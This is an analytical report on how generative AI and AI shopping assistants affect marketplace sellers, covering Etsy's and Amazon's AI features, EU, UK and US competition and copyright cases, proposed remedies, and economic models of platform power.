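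Etsy has also changed its terms so that it can train AI on its sellers' work from December 16, 2026. Okeke (2026) compared the old and new terms in *What Etsy sellers must know about new AI training rules*. The new ones let Etsy and its partners use sellers' content to develop AI, which Etsy says it will use for purposes such as improving search and detecting fraud. Some artists closed shops they had run for years. On November 23, Etsy added a promise not to train models that would replace sellers' creativity or copy their items, but it did not add an opt-out. Sataua (2026) reports in *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out* that some of those who left will not be back for the holiday season.

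Leaving Etsy may not protect work that a seller has already uploaded, because the licence she gave Etsy is perpetual and irrevocable. In Luo and colleagues' model, creators keep some of their sales because they can take their data with them. Etsy's sellers have only the company's promise to rely on, although it covers the use that would harm them most.

### From Rufus to Alexa for Shopping

Amazon's shopping assistant affects far more merchants than its T-shirt designs do. In May 2026 Amazon merged the assistant, Rufus, with its voice assistant to make Alexa for Shopping, which can track prices, reorder goods and buy things for customers. Hesse (2026) reports in *Alexa für Shopping* that it reached Germany and Austria on November 12, and that customers there can use it without a Prime membership or an Amazon speaker. Amazon has also begun inviting American customers to order by text message.

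Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that more than 400 million customers used the assistant in the twelve months to October 2026. Amazon also says that American customers who use it spend 50% more per order than those who don't. This doesn't show that the assistant makes people spend more, because somebody choosing a washing machine has more reason to ask for advice than somebody reordering soap.

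At the end of 2025, Amazon credited Rufus with nearly $12 billion a year in additional sales. That is about 1.4% of the $830 billion that Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Is Regaining 1P Unit Share* estimates customers spent on all goods through Amazon that year. Even if Amazon's figure is right, it doesn't show how Amazon and the merchants split the extra sales, or whether some merchants lost sales while the total grew.

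Merchants may lose sales because Amazon's assistant, Rufus, recommends so few products. Workflow Labs found that Rufus named about five products in an answer, while a search returned about 50, according to PPC Land. Products far down a search page presumably got few clicks anyway, so the merchants with most to lose are probably those who used to rank between about sixth and twentieth. Workflow Labs also found that Rufus was involved in 38% of Amazon sessions on Black Friday 2025, so the narrower choice would affect a large share of sales.

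### Does the assistant favour Amazon's own offers?

Amazon's brands ranked higher in ordinary search results than their visible features would predict, which gives reason to suspect that its assistant favors them too. No public test seems to have settled the question. A researcher could ask the assistant for a child's raincoat, type the same request into the search box, and compare how often the results came from Amazon's own brands or from its stock of other companies' coats. The test would need many real customers, because the assistant uses each person's purchase history. It would also have to account for price and delivery speed, which are legitimate reasons to recommend a product.

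Merchants can already pay for some exposure through the assistant. Since March 25, 2026, Amazon has charged advertisers for clicks on sponsored prompts, suggested questions that lead shoppers to a product. The charge gives Amazon a reason to recommend merchants who advertise, as well as its own goods. Amazon has not said whether replies by text message will contain advertisements (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*). A text message has room for very few products, so a paid place there would be worth more than one on a search page.

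### Experiments on AI tools and small sellers

The best evidence on how AI changes merchants' sales comes from another retail platform, which sells across borders. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised experiments run there in 2023 and 2024 with millions of users and products. It covers seven uses of AI, including answering customers' questions, matching shoppers with products, advertising and services for sellers.

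The effect on sales ranged from nothing to an increase of 16.3%, depending on how good the platform's existing method was. Four of the seven uses of generative AI raised sales, mostly because a larger share of the people who looked at a product bought it. Together, those four were worth about $5 per customer a year. Smaller and newer sellers gained the most. One plausible reason is that one-person shops, unlike large merchants, didn't already have staff who could answer questions in several languages.

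These results suggest that AI can help small merchants when the platform uses it to assist them. They are weaker evidence of what happens when every merchant has the tools. If a merchant's better listing wins a sale from a rival, she gains partly at the rival's expense, and her advantage shrinks once the rival has a better listing too. The experiments also measured short-term effects, before the platform or its sellers had much time to change their behaviour.

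### Shops that never joined Amazon

Amazon's assistant can send shoppers to independent merchants, including some that never agreed to sell through Amazon. In April 2025 Amazon began testing Buy for Me in its app. When a customer searches for a brand, the app may also show products from other companies' websites, a feature Amazon calls Shop Direct. The customer can go to the shop's own site or, for some products, press a "Buy for Me" button. Amazon's AI then enters the customer's address and payment details on the shop's site, and the shop ships the order.

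Sarah Burzio sells stationery, but not on Amazon. Around Christmas 2025, she noticed a run of orders from anonymous email addresses ending in buyforme.amazon. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that she didn't mind at first, because she was getting customers. Then people began to complain because Amazon's AI-written listings did not always match the goods.

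Other merchants had similar trouble. Amanda Stewart, who founded the children's clothing brand Mochi Kids, found 4,000 of her products on Amazon, according to The Decoder. A wholesale partner whose contract rules out sales on Amazon contacted her about them. Angie Chua, another shop owner, found that Amazon had illustrated her vinyl sticker with a photograph of trousers. BusinessCloud reports that two sellers told the Financial Times Amazon had sent them orders for goods that were out of stock, wrongly priced or mislabelled.

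In a survey Chua launched, 145 brands said they believed Amazon had listed their products without consent. This shows that the problem went beyond a few shops, but not how common it was, since annoyed owners are the most likely to answer. Amazon told Modern Retail (2026) that it was testing both features, that they brought businesses additional sales, and that any business could opt out by email. This leaves opting out to shop owners, who first have to discover that Amazon has listed their products.

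The known cases of displacement are small. Stewart received about 16 orders through Buy for Me in roughly two months, although she had 4,000 products on display, and she was paid for the goods she sold. Some of the buyers might never have found her shop otherwise. The greater loss is contact with the customer. An anonymous address doesn't tell Stewart who bought the dress, which makes it harder for her to turn the buyer into a regular, while Amazon knows who the buyer is and what she bought.

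Amazon went ahead despite the complaints. In March 2026 it began accepting product data from Feedonomics, Salsify and CedCommerce, companies that already manage merchants' listings, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon’s Shop Direct Expansion Catches Sellers Off Guard*. It also planned to let merchants send their own data. Up-to-date stock and price data should prevent many of the mistaken orders, and a merchant who sends data directly has at least chosen to take part. The evidence on their effect on merchants' sales still consists of individual accounts and Amazon's assurance that the features help.

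### When another company's assistant does the shopping

AI assistants can bypass marketplaces too. In September 2025 OpenAI let American users of ChatGPT buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat, and announced that shops using Shopify's software would follow. The seller still took the order and shipped the goods, and paid OpenAI a fee. This didn't displace the seller, but Etsy lost a visit during which the shopper might have looked at other things. In March 2026 OpenAI reportedly pulled back, leaving merchants to handle payment on their own sites while ChatGPT focused on helping people find products.

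Amazon has tried to keep outside AI shopping assistants off its site. Its dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for users, began in November 2025. A court temporarily barred the tool from Amazon in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026), but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity had broken computer-hacking laws. They reasoned that when a customer asks the tool to shop on Amazon, the customer, not Perplexity, accesses the site.

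The judges also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on September 10. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar such tools. That conclusion goes too far, because the court decided only whether a temporary ban should stand, and the lawsuit continued afterward.

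Amazon's complaint about Perplexity resembles the shop owners' complaint about Buy for Me. The court's reasoning might help Amazon defend Buy for Me's purchases, since a customer asks for each one. It would help less with the listings, because no customer asked Amazon to copy a shop's whole range into its app.

The ruling has not opened Amazon to every outside assistant. In September Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, from its site. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts on October 29 that few customers shop through outside agents because the experience is "still not great". He expects Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent on Amazon. He has an obvious interest in that outcome, though OpenAI's retreat is consistent with his view. Meta, by contrast, says shopping is the most common use of Muse, but that doesn't show how many users buy anything.

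Independent merchants could gain if outside assistants become popular. Suppose a merchant sells a $40 raincoat on Amazon and pays a 15% commission, or $6. If a customer uses an assistant to buy the same coat from her own website, she saves the $6, minus whatever the assistant's owner charges, and she learns who the customer is. But a merchant who sells only on Amazon could lose sales, because assistants that Amazon blocks may not find her coat. There don't seem to be any public figures on how much small merchants sell through outside assistants, so these are only possibilities for now.

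### The independent sellers' share of Amazon's sales

If Amazon were replacing merchants on a large scale, its own share of the goods sold on its site should be rising. Amazon reports the share of units, meaning individual items, that independent sellers account for. Between 2013 and 2016, this rose by a percentage point in each of eleven consecutive quarters. It peaked at 62% in the last quarter of 2024 and has since slipped:

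| Quarter | Independent sellers' share of units |
|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 62% |
| Q3 2025 | 62% |
| Q4 2025 | 61% |
| Q1 2026 | 60% |

Marketplace Pulse notes that independent sellers' share of items sold on Amazon had never before fallen for two quarters in a row since Amazon began reporting it in 2004. The most likely cause is groceries, which Amazon mostly sells itself. Its sales of perishable food grew fortyfold in a year, and shoppers buy many cheap grocery items at a time. If independent sellers account for 62 of every 100 items sold and Amazon then sells 3.3 more grocery items, their share falls to 60% without any merchant losing a sale.

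The Whole Foods supermarkets that Marketplace Pulse also mentions cannot explain the change, because the unit figures exclude them, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Grew North American Sales 11% in 3rd Quarter 2025*. The growth must come from groceries ordered from Amazon itself.

Independent sellers as a group were still growing. Customers bought 15% more items in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Independent sellers' share of items fell from 61% or 62% over that year, so they sold roughly 11% to 13% more. They also account for an estimated 69% of the value of goods sold, so their average item costs about one and a half times as much as Amazon's. Share by value would be a better guide than share by units while groceries are growing so fast, but the 69% figure is an outside estimate.

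Neither figure reflects every way AI might hurt a merchant. Amazon counts any outside company as an independent seller, so the 60% includes both a large manufacturer and a woman sewing raincoats at home. If the assistant recommends the manufacturer's coat instead of hers, she loses the sale but the share does not change.

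## Which rules restrain a platform that competes with its sellers?

No general law in the European Union, Britain or the United States stops a marketplace platform from selling AI output in competition with its sellers. The closest rules limit its use of sellers' private data, the prominence it gives its own goods, and copying without permission. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with shops and search engines in mind, and the rules fit poorly when a platform makes the product only after a buyer asks for it.

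### Sellers' private data

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) binds companies that the European Commission has named as gatekeepers, including Amazon, Apple and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Article 6(2), reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, bars a gatekeeper from using non-public data that its sellers or their customers generate on the platform to compete with those sellers. The ban also covers data that the gatekeeper can infer from sellers' business.

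This rule targets a platform that tracks which of its sellers' products succeed and then takes them over. In Europe, for example, Amazon may not use a designer's private sales figures to decide which mugs to make. But an image generator can work without those figures, because customers describe what they want.

It is less clear whether Article 6(2) covers training. The Act's definition of data includes visual and sound recordings, so a photograph could count. A stock-photo library shows everyone a watermarked preview but gives the full-size file only to paying customers. A photographer could argue that the full-size file is therefore non-public data, which the platform may not use to build a competing product. The platform could reply that anyone can buy the file. That reply is stronger for e-books, which anyone can read for a few dollars. No court or regulator seems to have decided this.

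The answer would currently make no practical difference for stock images, because none of the libraries is a gatekeeper. Ordinary competition law is not much more promising, since it usually applies only to dominant companies, and the British regulator did not expect even a merger of Getty and Shutterstock to harm competition in stock content.

### Favouring the platform's own products

Article 6(5) bans a gatekeeper from ranking its own products above similar ones from other companies. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), decided on July 23, the European Commission found that Google Search had broken this rule by favouring Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games, a list that does not include AI-written answers. The Commission fined Alphabet and ordered it to stop.

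This rule fits shopping assistants better than it fits platforms' other AI products. The Act defines ranking as the relative prominence of goods, whatever technology presents them and even if there is only one result, and the definition mentions virtual assistants. If Amazon's assistant recommended Amazon's raincoat over a similar coat with better reviews, Amazon would not be exempt just because a conversation has no search page. The Commission, unlike outside researchers, can also demand the company's records.

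The rule does much less to restrain generators. It does not govern prices, and in Luo and colleagues' model the platform displaces artists by making their work too expensive. Lawyers could also dispute whether a picture generated only when a customer asks for it is "similar" to a photograph. A function that Apple builds into iOS does not appear in any ranking.

Article 6(7) of the Act may help app developers more, because it gives them access to the same features of a phone's operating system that the gatekeeper's own services use. On July 16, 2026, the Commission ordered Google to open Android to competing AI services, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). An independent writing assistant probably gains more from working inside every app, as the phone maker's own assistant does, than from a better place in the app store.

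Enforcement is also slow. The Commission opened its Google Search case in March 2024 and took nearly 28 months to reach a decision. A stock library can add an AI generator and lose many of its artists in much less time.

### Britain's rules for individual companies

The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, can write rules for a single company once it has given that company "strategic market status". These tailored rules suit generated products better than a fixed list of bans, because the regulator can respond to a particular AI feature.

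On June 3, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a conduct requirement on Google's search engine. The *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses that content. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, which includes an illustrator with a portfolio site. The illustrator gets no such control over Adobe Stock, because the rule covers only Google. PPC Land reports that Google could let publishers opt out page by page in general search, but would need the nine months it has to comply.

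A second requirement, on fair ranking in Google Search, followed on June 17, according to the law firm Steptoe. For app stores, the CMA has so far relied on commitments that Apple and Google offered in February 2026. Both companies made commitments on how they review and rank apps, and Apple also agreed to make it easier for developers to request access to iOS functions. The law firm Kennedys notes that these commitments are not formal requirements, although the CMA could impose requirements if the companies break them. Fairer app review would matter to a company like Replit, which waited four months for an update.

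### Google's answers and publishers' work

The European Commission's investigation of Google's AI answers is the closest case on whether a platform may build a rival product from the work of people who depend on it. Web publishers don't sell through Google, but they rely on it for readers, much as a photographer relies on an image library for buyers. AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many searches, can answer a question so fully that readers don't click through to the article. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that news publishers had lost traffic since Google introduced AI Overviews, according to Fortune (2026).

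The Commission opened the case in December 2025 under the EU's general competition rules. It suspects that Google used publishers' content without paying them properly or letting them refuse (European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*). A publisher could refuse only by giving up some or all of its visibility in search, which few can do without.

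SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025) explains that the investigation also covers YouTube videos. The people who upload them are in a position even closer to that of a marketplace seller. They have to let Google use their videos for purposes that include AI training, and Google does not pay them for that. Artists on Adobe Stock can't opt out either, although Adobe does pay them a bonus. If the Commission decided that YouTube's terms were unfair, it would be objecting to the contract itself, which copyright law mostly leaves alone. But the finding would apply only to dominant companies.

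Google announced an AI opt-out in June 2026. The Commission then sent publishers a questionnaire about it, with replies due by August 28. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that their answers may decide whether the opt-out is enough. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October the groups sent the Commission evidence from the July 22 launch of AI Overviews in France. The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, but it has no deadline.

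A French press association has also asked France's competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). An opt-out would not satisfy publishers who want to appear in the answers and earn money from them.

### The American case against Amazon

American law has no equivalent of Article 6(5), so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to prove that Amazon holds a monopoly and maintains it illegally. The FTC and 17 states sued in September 2023, and their lawsuit has little to do with AI. According to Reuters' *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon*, their main accusation is that Amazon fights its sellers' efforts to offer lower prices elsewhere. They also accuse Amazon of putting its own products ahead of better ones in search results.

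The FTC's accusation that Amazon punishes merchants for offering lower prices elsewhere matters for shopping assistants. A merchant who keeps $34 of a $40 raincoat after Amazon's commission could charge $34 on her own website and earn the same, and an outside assistant comparing prices would send buyers there. If Amazon punishes merchants for doing this, she has to charge $40 in both places, and the assistant has no cheaper offer to find. A victory for the FTC could help independent sellers reach customers without Amazon, but it would not stop Amazon from generating T-shirt designs.

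Judge John Chun let the FTC's antitrust case against Amazon proceed in 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). He had planned the trial for October 2026, but by early 2026 it had moved to March 29, 2027, partly because of a government shutdown, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*. *Amazon, DC AG Delay Antitrust Trial, Again* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a similar case by the District of Columbia has been delayed to September 2027.

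### Copyright and the market for books

Copyright restrains training only if the developer copied works without permission and has no defence. In the United States the usual defence is fair use. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose. The displacement of sellers is relevant to the effect on the market.

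In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria considered three ways this might harm authors. The first was that Llama might reproduce the books, but the evidence showed that it could produce only short fragments. The second was that authors might lose fees for training licences, which he rejected as circular because it assumes that they are entitled to the fees. He took the third, dilution, much more seriously. A model trained on books can help people produce so many competing books that the originals sell less, even if no new book copies an old one. He thought this would hardly hurt a famous writer such as Agatha Christie but might keep the next one from being noticed.

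Meta won anyway, because Chhabria found its use highly transformative. That meant the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence to support such a win (PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026)). The ruling binds only those thirteen authors. In June 2026 they asked him for permission to appeal, pointing out that courts had already disagreed on the question (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*).

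One of those disagreements was with Judge William Alsup, who had ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* two days before Chhabria's ruling. Alsup compared the authors' complaint about competing works to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing writers. On this view, copyright protects an author's words but not her market share. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product with which one person can generate countless competing works. In a May 2025 report, the Copyright Office had also treated dilution as a real harm, though it said only that some training may be fair use and some may not (EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*).

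Chhabria's reply seems better to me than Alsup's comparison on the facts, but that does not settle the law. 

Authors now have sales data that the Kadrey plaintiffs lacked. For example, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per novel fell in most genres, but their study can't prove that AI was the cause. Authors would also have to show that training on their books made the flood of AI-written novels worse, since a model trained only on licensed and very old books could write novels too.

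The next test may come in the publisher Entrepreneur Media's related lawsuit against Meta. Judge Chhabria has moved the trial up to May 3, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). As the title suggests, much of the argument may be about how Meta obtained the books.

### The Westlaw ruling

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first American appeals court to rule on copying for AI training. ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS and based thousands of the questions in them on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that its editors write for court opinions. The court held that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use.

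ROSS argued that its customers never saw the headnotes, but the judges considered the finished product's purpose. Both companies used the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, and ROSS wanted to take Westlaw's customers. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the ruling, quotes the court's answer to the claim that copying was the quick way to write questions: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

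Like ROSS, a stock library's image generator is sold to the same customers and for the same purpose as the material it learned from. But it makes new pictures, while ROSS only returned passages from existing court opinions. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed that ROSS's AI was not generative and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

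Both sides of the wider debate have claimed that the ruling matters beyond Westlaw. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, makes this claim in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) makes it too, but criticises the court for doing a disservice to fair use. The decision does not bind the California courts hearing many of the lawsuits against AI developers, so its influence there will depend on how persuasive judges find it.

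### When the seller has already agreed

Fair use matters only if the copying lacked permission, and marketplace sellers have often given it, at least as Adobe and Etsy read their own terms. If such terms cover training, the training does not infringe, even if the artist loses sales as a result. A photographer may therefore have no claim against a stock library that sells generated pictures next to hers, although a novelist who never did business with Meta can sue it over training.

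Some claims could survive. An old contract that lets a picture library use images to run and promote its service may not cover a product that replaces those images, and a court would have to interpret the wording. EU copyright law also entitles authors who license their work to appropriate and proportionate pay, though no case seems to have applied this to AI training on a marketplace. A contract binds only those who accepted it, so it would not bind an artist whose picture a seller copied and uploaded.

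Some platforms, such as Magnific, rent generators from other companies. An artist who objects to how one of these models was trained has to sue the company that trained it, and her agreement with the platform may be irrelevant to the case.

### Four proposed remedies

Reformers have proposed to separate the platform from the seller, to give creators an opt-out and pay for training, to label AI products and to limit uploads. Each affects different routes of displacement:

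| Route | Separation | Opt-out and pay | Labels | Upload limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own generator | Removes it from the marketplace | Raises its cost | Helps buyers avoid it | No effect |
| Production tool | Depends on how the law defines the platform's business | Raises its cost if sellers' work trained it | Helps buyers avoid it | No effect |
| AI-made listing | No effect | Raises the cost of the underlying model | Helps buyers avoid it | Slows the flood |
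| Shopping assistant | Removes the reason to favour the platform's goods | Little effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Outside generator | No effect | Raises its cost | Little effect | No effect |

**Separation.** Lina Khan, the legal scholar who chaired the FTC when it sued Amazon, argued in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) that dominant platforms should not compete with the businesses that depend on them. Her precedents include a 1906 law that barred American railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Under such a rule, a stock library could not sell its own generated images, but an independent company could sell them there on the same terms as any artist. The library would keep $6.70 of a $10 sale whether the customer chose a photograph or a generated image, so it would no longer gain the $3.19 it now makes by replacing a photograph.

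Hagiu and colleagues' finding that a ban can hurt buyers is a serious objection to separation, because it holds even when the platform copies its sellers. Another objection in the case of AI is that artists could lose just as many sales to a separate company's generator. Defenders of separation can answer that its purpose is to remove a conflict of interest, so that whoever sets prices and search rankings has no stake in the outcome. This answer works well for a stock library but less well for Apple, where a regulator would have to decide whether spelling correction is a separate product or part of a phone.

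On March 10, 2026, the European Parliament voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for stronger rights over the use of copyrighted works in AI training. The official summary of the Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) describes current law as insufficient for licensing works to generative AI. The Brussels Times' *Protect EU media and creatives from generative AI, says European Parliament* reports that members want voluntary collective licences for each sector, open to individual creators, and suggest that the EU's intellectual property office could run an opt-out list. The resolution is not law, and *AI and copyright* (Szczepanski, 2026) describes it as a political signal to the Commission, which would have to propose legislation.

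An individual opt-out does little for a photographer, because the generator hardly needs her pictures and will still compete with her. Compensation can increase displacement when it makes artists content to stay without sales. Collective licensing addresses the weakness of individual opt-outs better than it addresses this problem with compensation. Suppose ten equal artists together earn $100, and a generator trained on their work would raise total revenue to $130 but take half of it, leaving them with $65. As a group, they should refuse unless they receive at least $35 of the generator's $65, or about 54%. Negotiating alone, as in Keinan and Ben-Porat's model, each might accept a tenth.

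The artists would still sell less, but they would share the revenue from the work that replaced theirs. However, a marketplace whose contracts already allow training has no reason to join a voluntary scheme, so a law would have to stop platforms from making training a condition of selling. It might also need to exempt the artists from competition law, which can treat joint bargaining by independent businesses as price-fixing.

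Amazon already requires authors to tell it about their use of AI, and it could show this information to shoppers at little cost. EU law does not require such labels for novels, because the AI Act's duty to disclose AI-written text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

The stock image library that Goldberg and Lam studied required labels on AI images, but artists working without AI still lost nearly three in ten sales. Labels may work better for books, because readers may care more than picture buyers about who made the work. But dishonest authors would not disclose their use of AI, and software that detects it will sometimes flag books written without it. If Amazon receives 120,000 new e-books without AI text each month and a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, 120 of those books would be falsely labeled. Amazon would need people to review appeals.

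Upload limits reduce dilution directly, and Amazon's limit shows that a platform can introduce one without waiting for a law. But a cap restricts how many products a seller can upload, not how many copies each one sells, so it hardly affects the best-selling AI-heavy novels. A low cap would also hurt honest sellers with large collections, such as a photographer who returns from a trip with 500 good pictures. Platforms could instead raise the limit for sellers whose earlier work has sold, although that would favour established sellers over newcomers.

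A platform with its own generator also has a reason to set the cap low. A limit of two pictures a week would apply to every artist on a stock library, including those who use AI, while the library's generator could still make as many pictures as customers asked for.

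## Does AI generation concentrate economic power in the platforms?

Rules on platforms matter most if AI lets a platform dictate terms to sellers who have nowhere else to go. Economic power here means being able to raise a commission, push a product down the search results or change a contract without losing the sellers. Judging by the figures so far, AI seems to strengthen platforms that can keep their buyers, such as Amazon, and weaken those that can't, such as the stock-image libraries. Part of what the libraries lose goes to model developers, the companies that train the general AI models that platforms and sellers build on.

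### What a seller knows

When AI can make a picture for a few cents, being able to make one no longer earns much. Platforms already have what remains scarce: customers who start their searches there, records of what those customers want, and often the right to train AI on sellers' work. Sellers still have their knowledge of the trade, such as how to light a dark church for a wedding or which raincoats local parents like.

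In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that good decisions depend on facts that only people on the spot know, and that nobody can collect those facts in one place. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI weakens this argument because it can turn much local knowledge into data that a central owner can copy, and can process far more of that data than a human manager could.

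Some retailers centralised decisions long before generative AI. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers went on to choose what each store stocked. Marketplace platforms have also had their sellers' sales data for years. Generative AI also gives platforms some of the sellers' know-how, because a generator trained on thousands of wedding photographs reproduces some of what the photographers knew about light.

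Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a company with a headquarters and two local managers, who could be running two cafés. Each manager puts effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes, and no contract can specify that effort in advance. If nobody else can acquire her knowledge, she should own the café, because her effort then pays off even if she falls out with headquarters. Once AI can transfer the knowledge, headquarters can own and coordinate both cafés. This is sure to produce more in total if

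λ > 1 + 3α.

λ is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value that she could realise without headquarters. For central control to be the better arrangement, coordination has to make her effort more than 30% more valuable if α is 0.1, and more than 150% more valuable if α is 0.5. A photographer who reaches buyers only through a stock library has a low α, so a small gain from coordination is enough to favour central control.

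Headquarters also has to keep up with every café. Suppose there are 100 of them and α is 0.1. If headquarters can handle only ten, coordination must make effort 11 times as valuable to meet the condition. If AI lets it handle all 100, an improvement of about 10% is enough.

These results concern total output, and the managers and headquarters in the model choose the arrangement together. A platform chooses for itself, and sellers may not share in the gain. How much a seller gets depends on what she and the platform could each earn without the other.

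Suppose a photographer and a platform together earn $100 a month from her pictures. She could earn $30 through her own website, and the platform could earn nothing from those customers without her. If they split the extra $70 equally, as the model would for two parties, she gets $65 and the platform gets $35. Now suppose the platform could earn $60 by offering the same customers generated pictures. Working together then adds only $10 to what they could earn apart, so she gets $35 and the platform gets $65, even though she sells as many pictures as before. Platforms set rates instead of bargaining with each artist, so this shift would appear as a higher commission.

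### Cheap tools for everyone

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also move knowledge from the center to local operators. A restaurant chain's headquarters has expertise in marketing and supply, while a manual already covers many of the local managers' decisions. An independent owner with powerful AI could forecast demand and plan stock as a chain does, and might not need to join one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect central control to prevail wherever coordination is valuable enough.

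Goldfarb's examples are Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which give small sellers advanced tools for logistics and payments while leaving them to decide what to sell. Merchants who use Shopify's software have their own websites and deal with their own customers. On Amazon's marketplace, Amazon controls the search page and the commission, so one company can set the terms for millions of people who make their own business decisions.

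Cheap generation should also bring in new platforms. Magnific, the former stock library Freepik, passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue in November, up from $230 million in April (Constantin, 2026, *Magnific passes $300M ARR, eyes $1bn and its first outside funding*). It did so largely with other companies' models, which its competitors can also rent. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by only months. A newcomer can therefore offer a good generator without spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, although it still has to find customers.

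Listing on several platforms gives sellers only limited protection because buyers tend to use just one, and it gives them none when every library has an AI generator.

Buyers' freedom to leave matters more, and AI agents could increase it. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, is named after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. Finding prices, negotiating and checking that the other side delivers all take time. Agents could do most of this work very cheaply. Marketplaces exist partly because people can't search thousands of sellers themselves, so a buyer whose agent can search them has less need of a marketplace. A co-author, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon.

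The effect of AI shopping agents on platform power depends largely on who provides the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform lends them. A user's own agent can compare sites and remember the user's tastes wherever they shop. The platform's agent has better access to stock and order data, but it may steer users towards choices that benefit the platform and make it harder for them to leave. Platforms can also restrict outside agents, as Amazon did when it blocked Meta's.

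In the photographer's example, if outside agents found her enough customers to earn $50 without the platform, and the platform still could not replace her, her share of the $100 would rise from $65 to $75. The same technology therefore raises or lowers a seller's income depending on whether it improves her alternatives more than the platform's.

Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to make price differences disappear, since anyone could compare shops. Differences persisted, partly because sellers made comparison harder. AI agents may flood marketplaces with listings, and Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with charges or limits. A charge for each listing would give the platform more income from sellers and would fall hardest on people who sell little.

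### Who supplies the platform's AI?

When a platform replaces its artists with another company's AI model, its suppliers change from many artists with little bargaining power to a few model developers, some of which are much larger than the platform.

Magnific's chief executive, Joaquín Cuenca, told Constantin that the company already spends hundreds of millions of dollars generating what users ask for, though he didn't give a period. If it spends at least $200 million a year, generation takes at least two-thirds of its current annual revenue, while a typical stock library pays artists about a third of each sale. Magnific makes only a thin profit before interest, tax and similar items. Cuenca also said that users want every better model on the day it comes out, so the company can't easily save money by staying with an old one.

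The $10 picture shows how much power a developer could have. The table assumes that the platform uses an outside model and that the generated picture sells for the same price as a photograph. The last two rows give the most a developer could charge.

| How the platform supplies the picture | Artist gets | Platform keeps | Developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses a photograph | $3.30 | $6.70 | – |
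| Generates it, with several equally good models to choose from | – | $9.89 | $0.11 |
| Generates it with one indispensable model, for a buyer who would also accept a photograph | – | Just over $6.70 | Just under $3.30 |
| Generates it with one indispensable model, for a buyer who wants only AI output | – | Close to nothing | Close to $10 |

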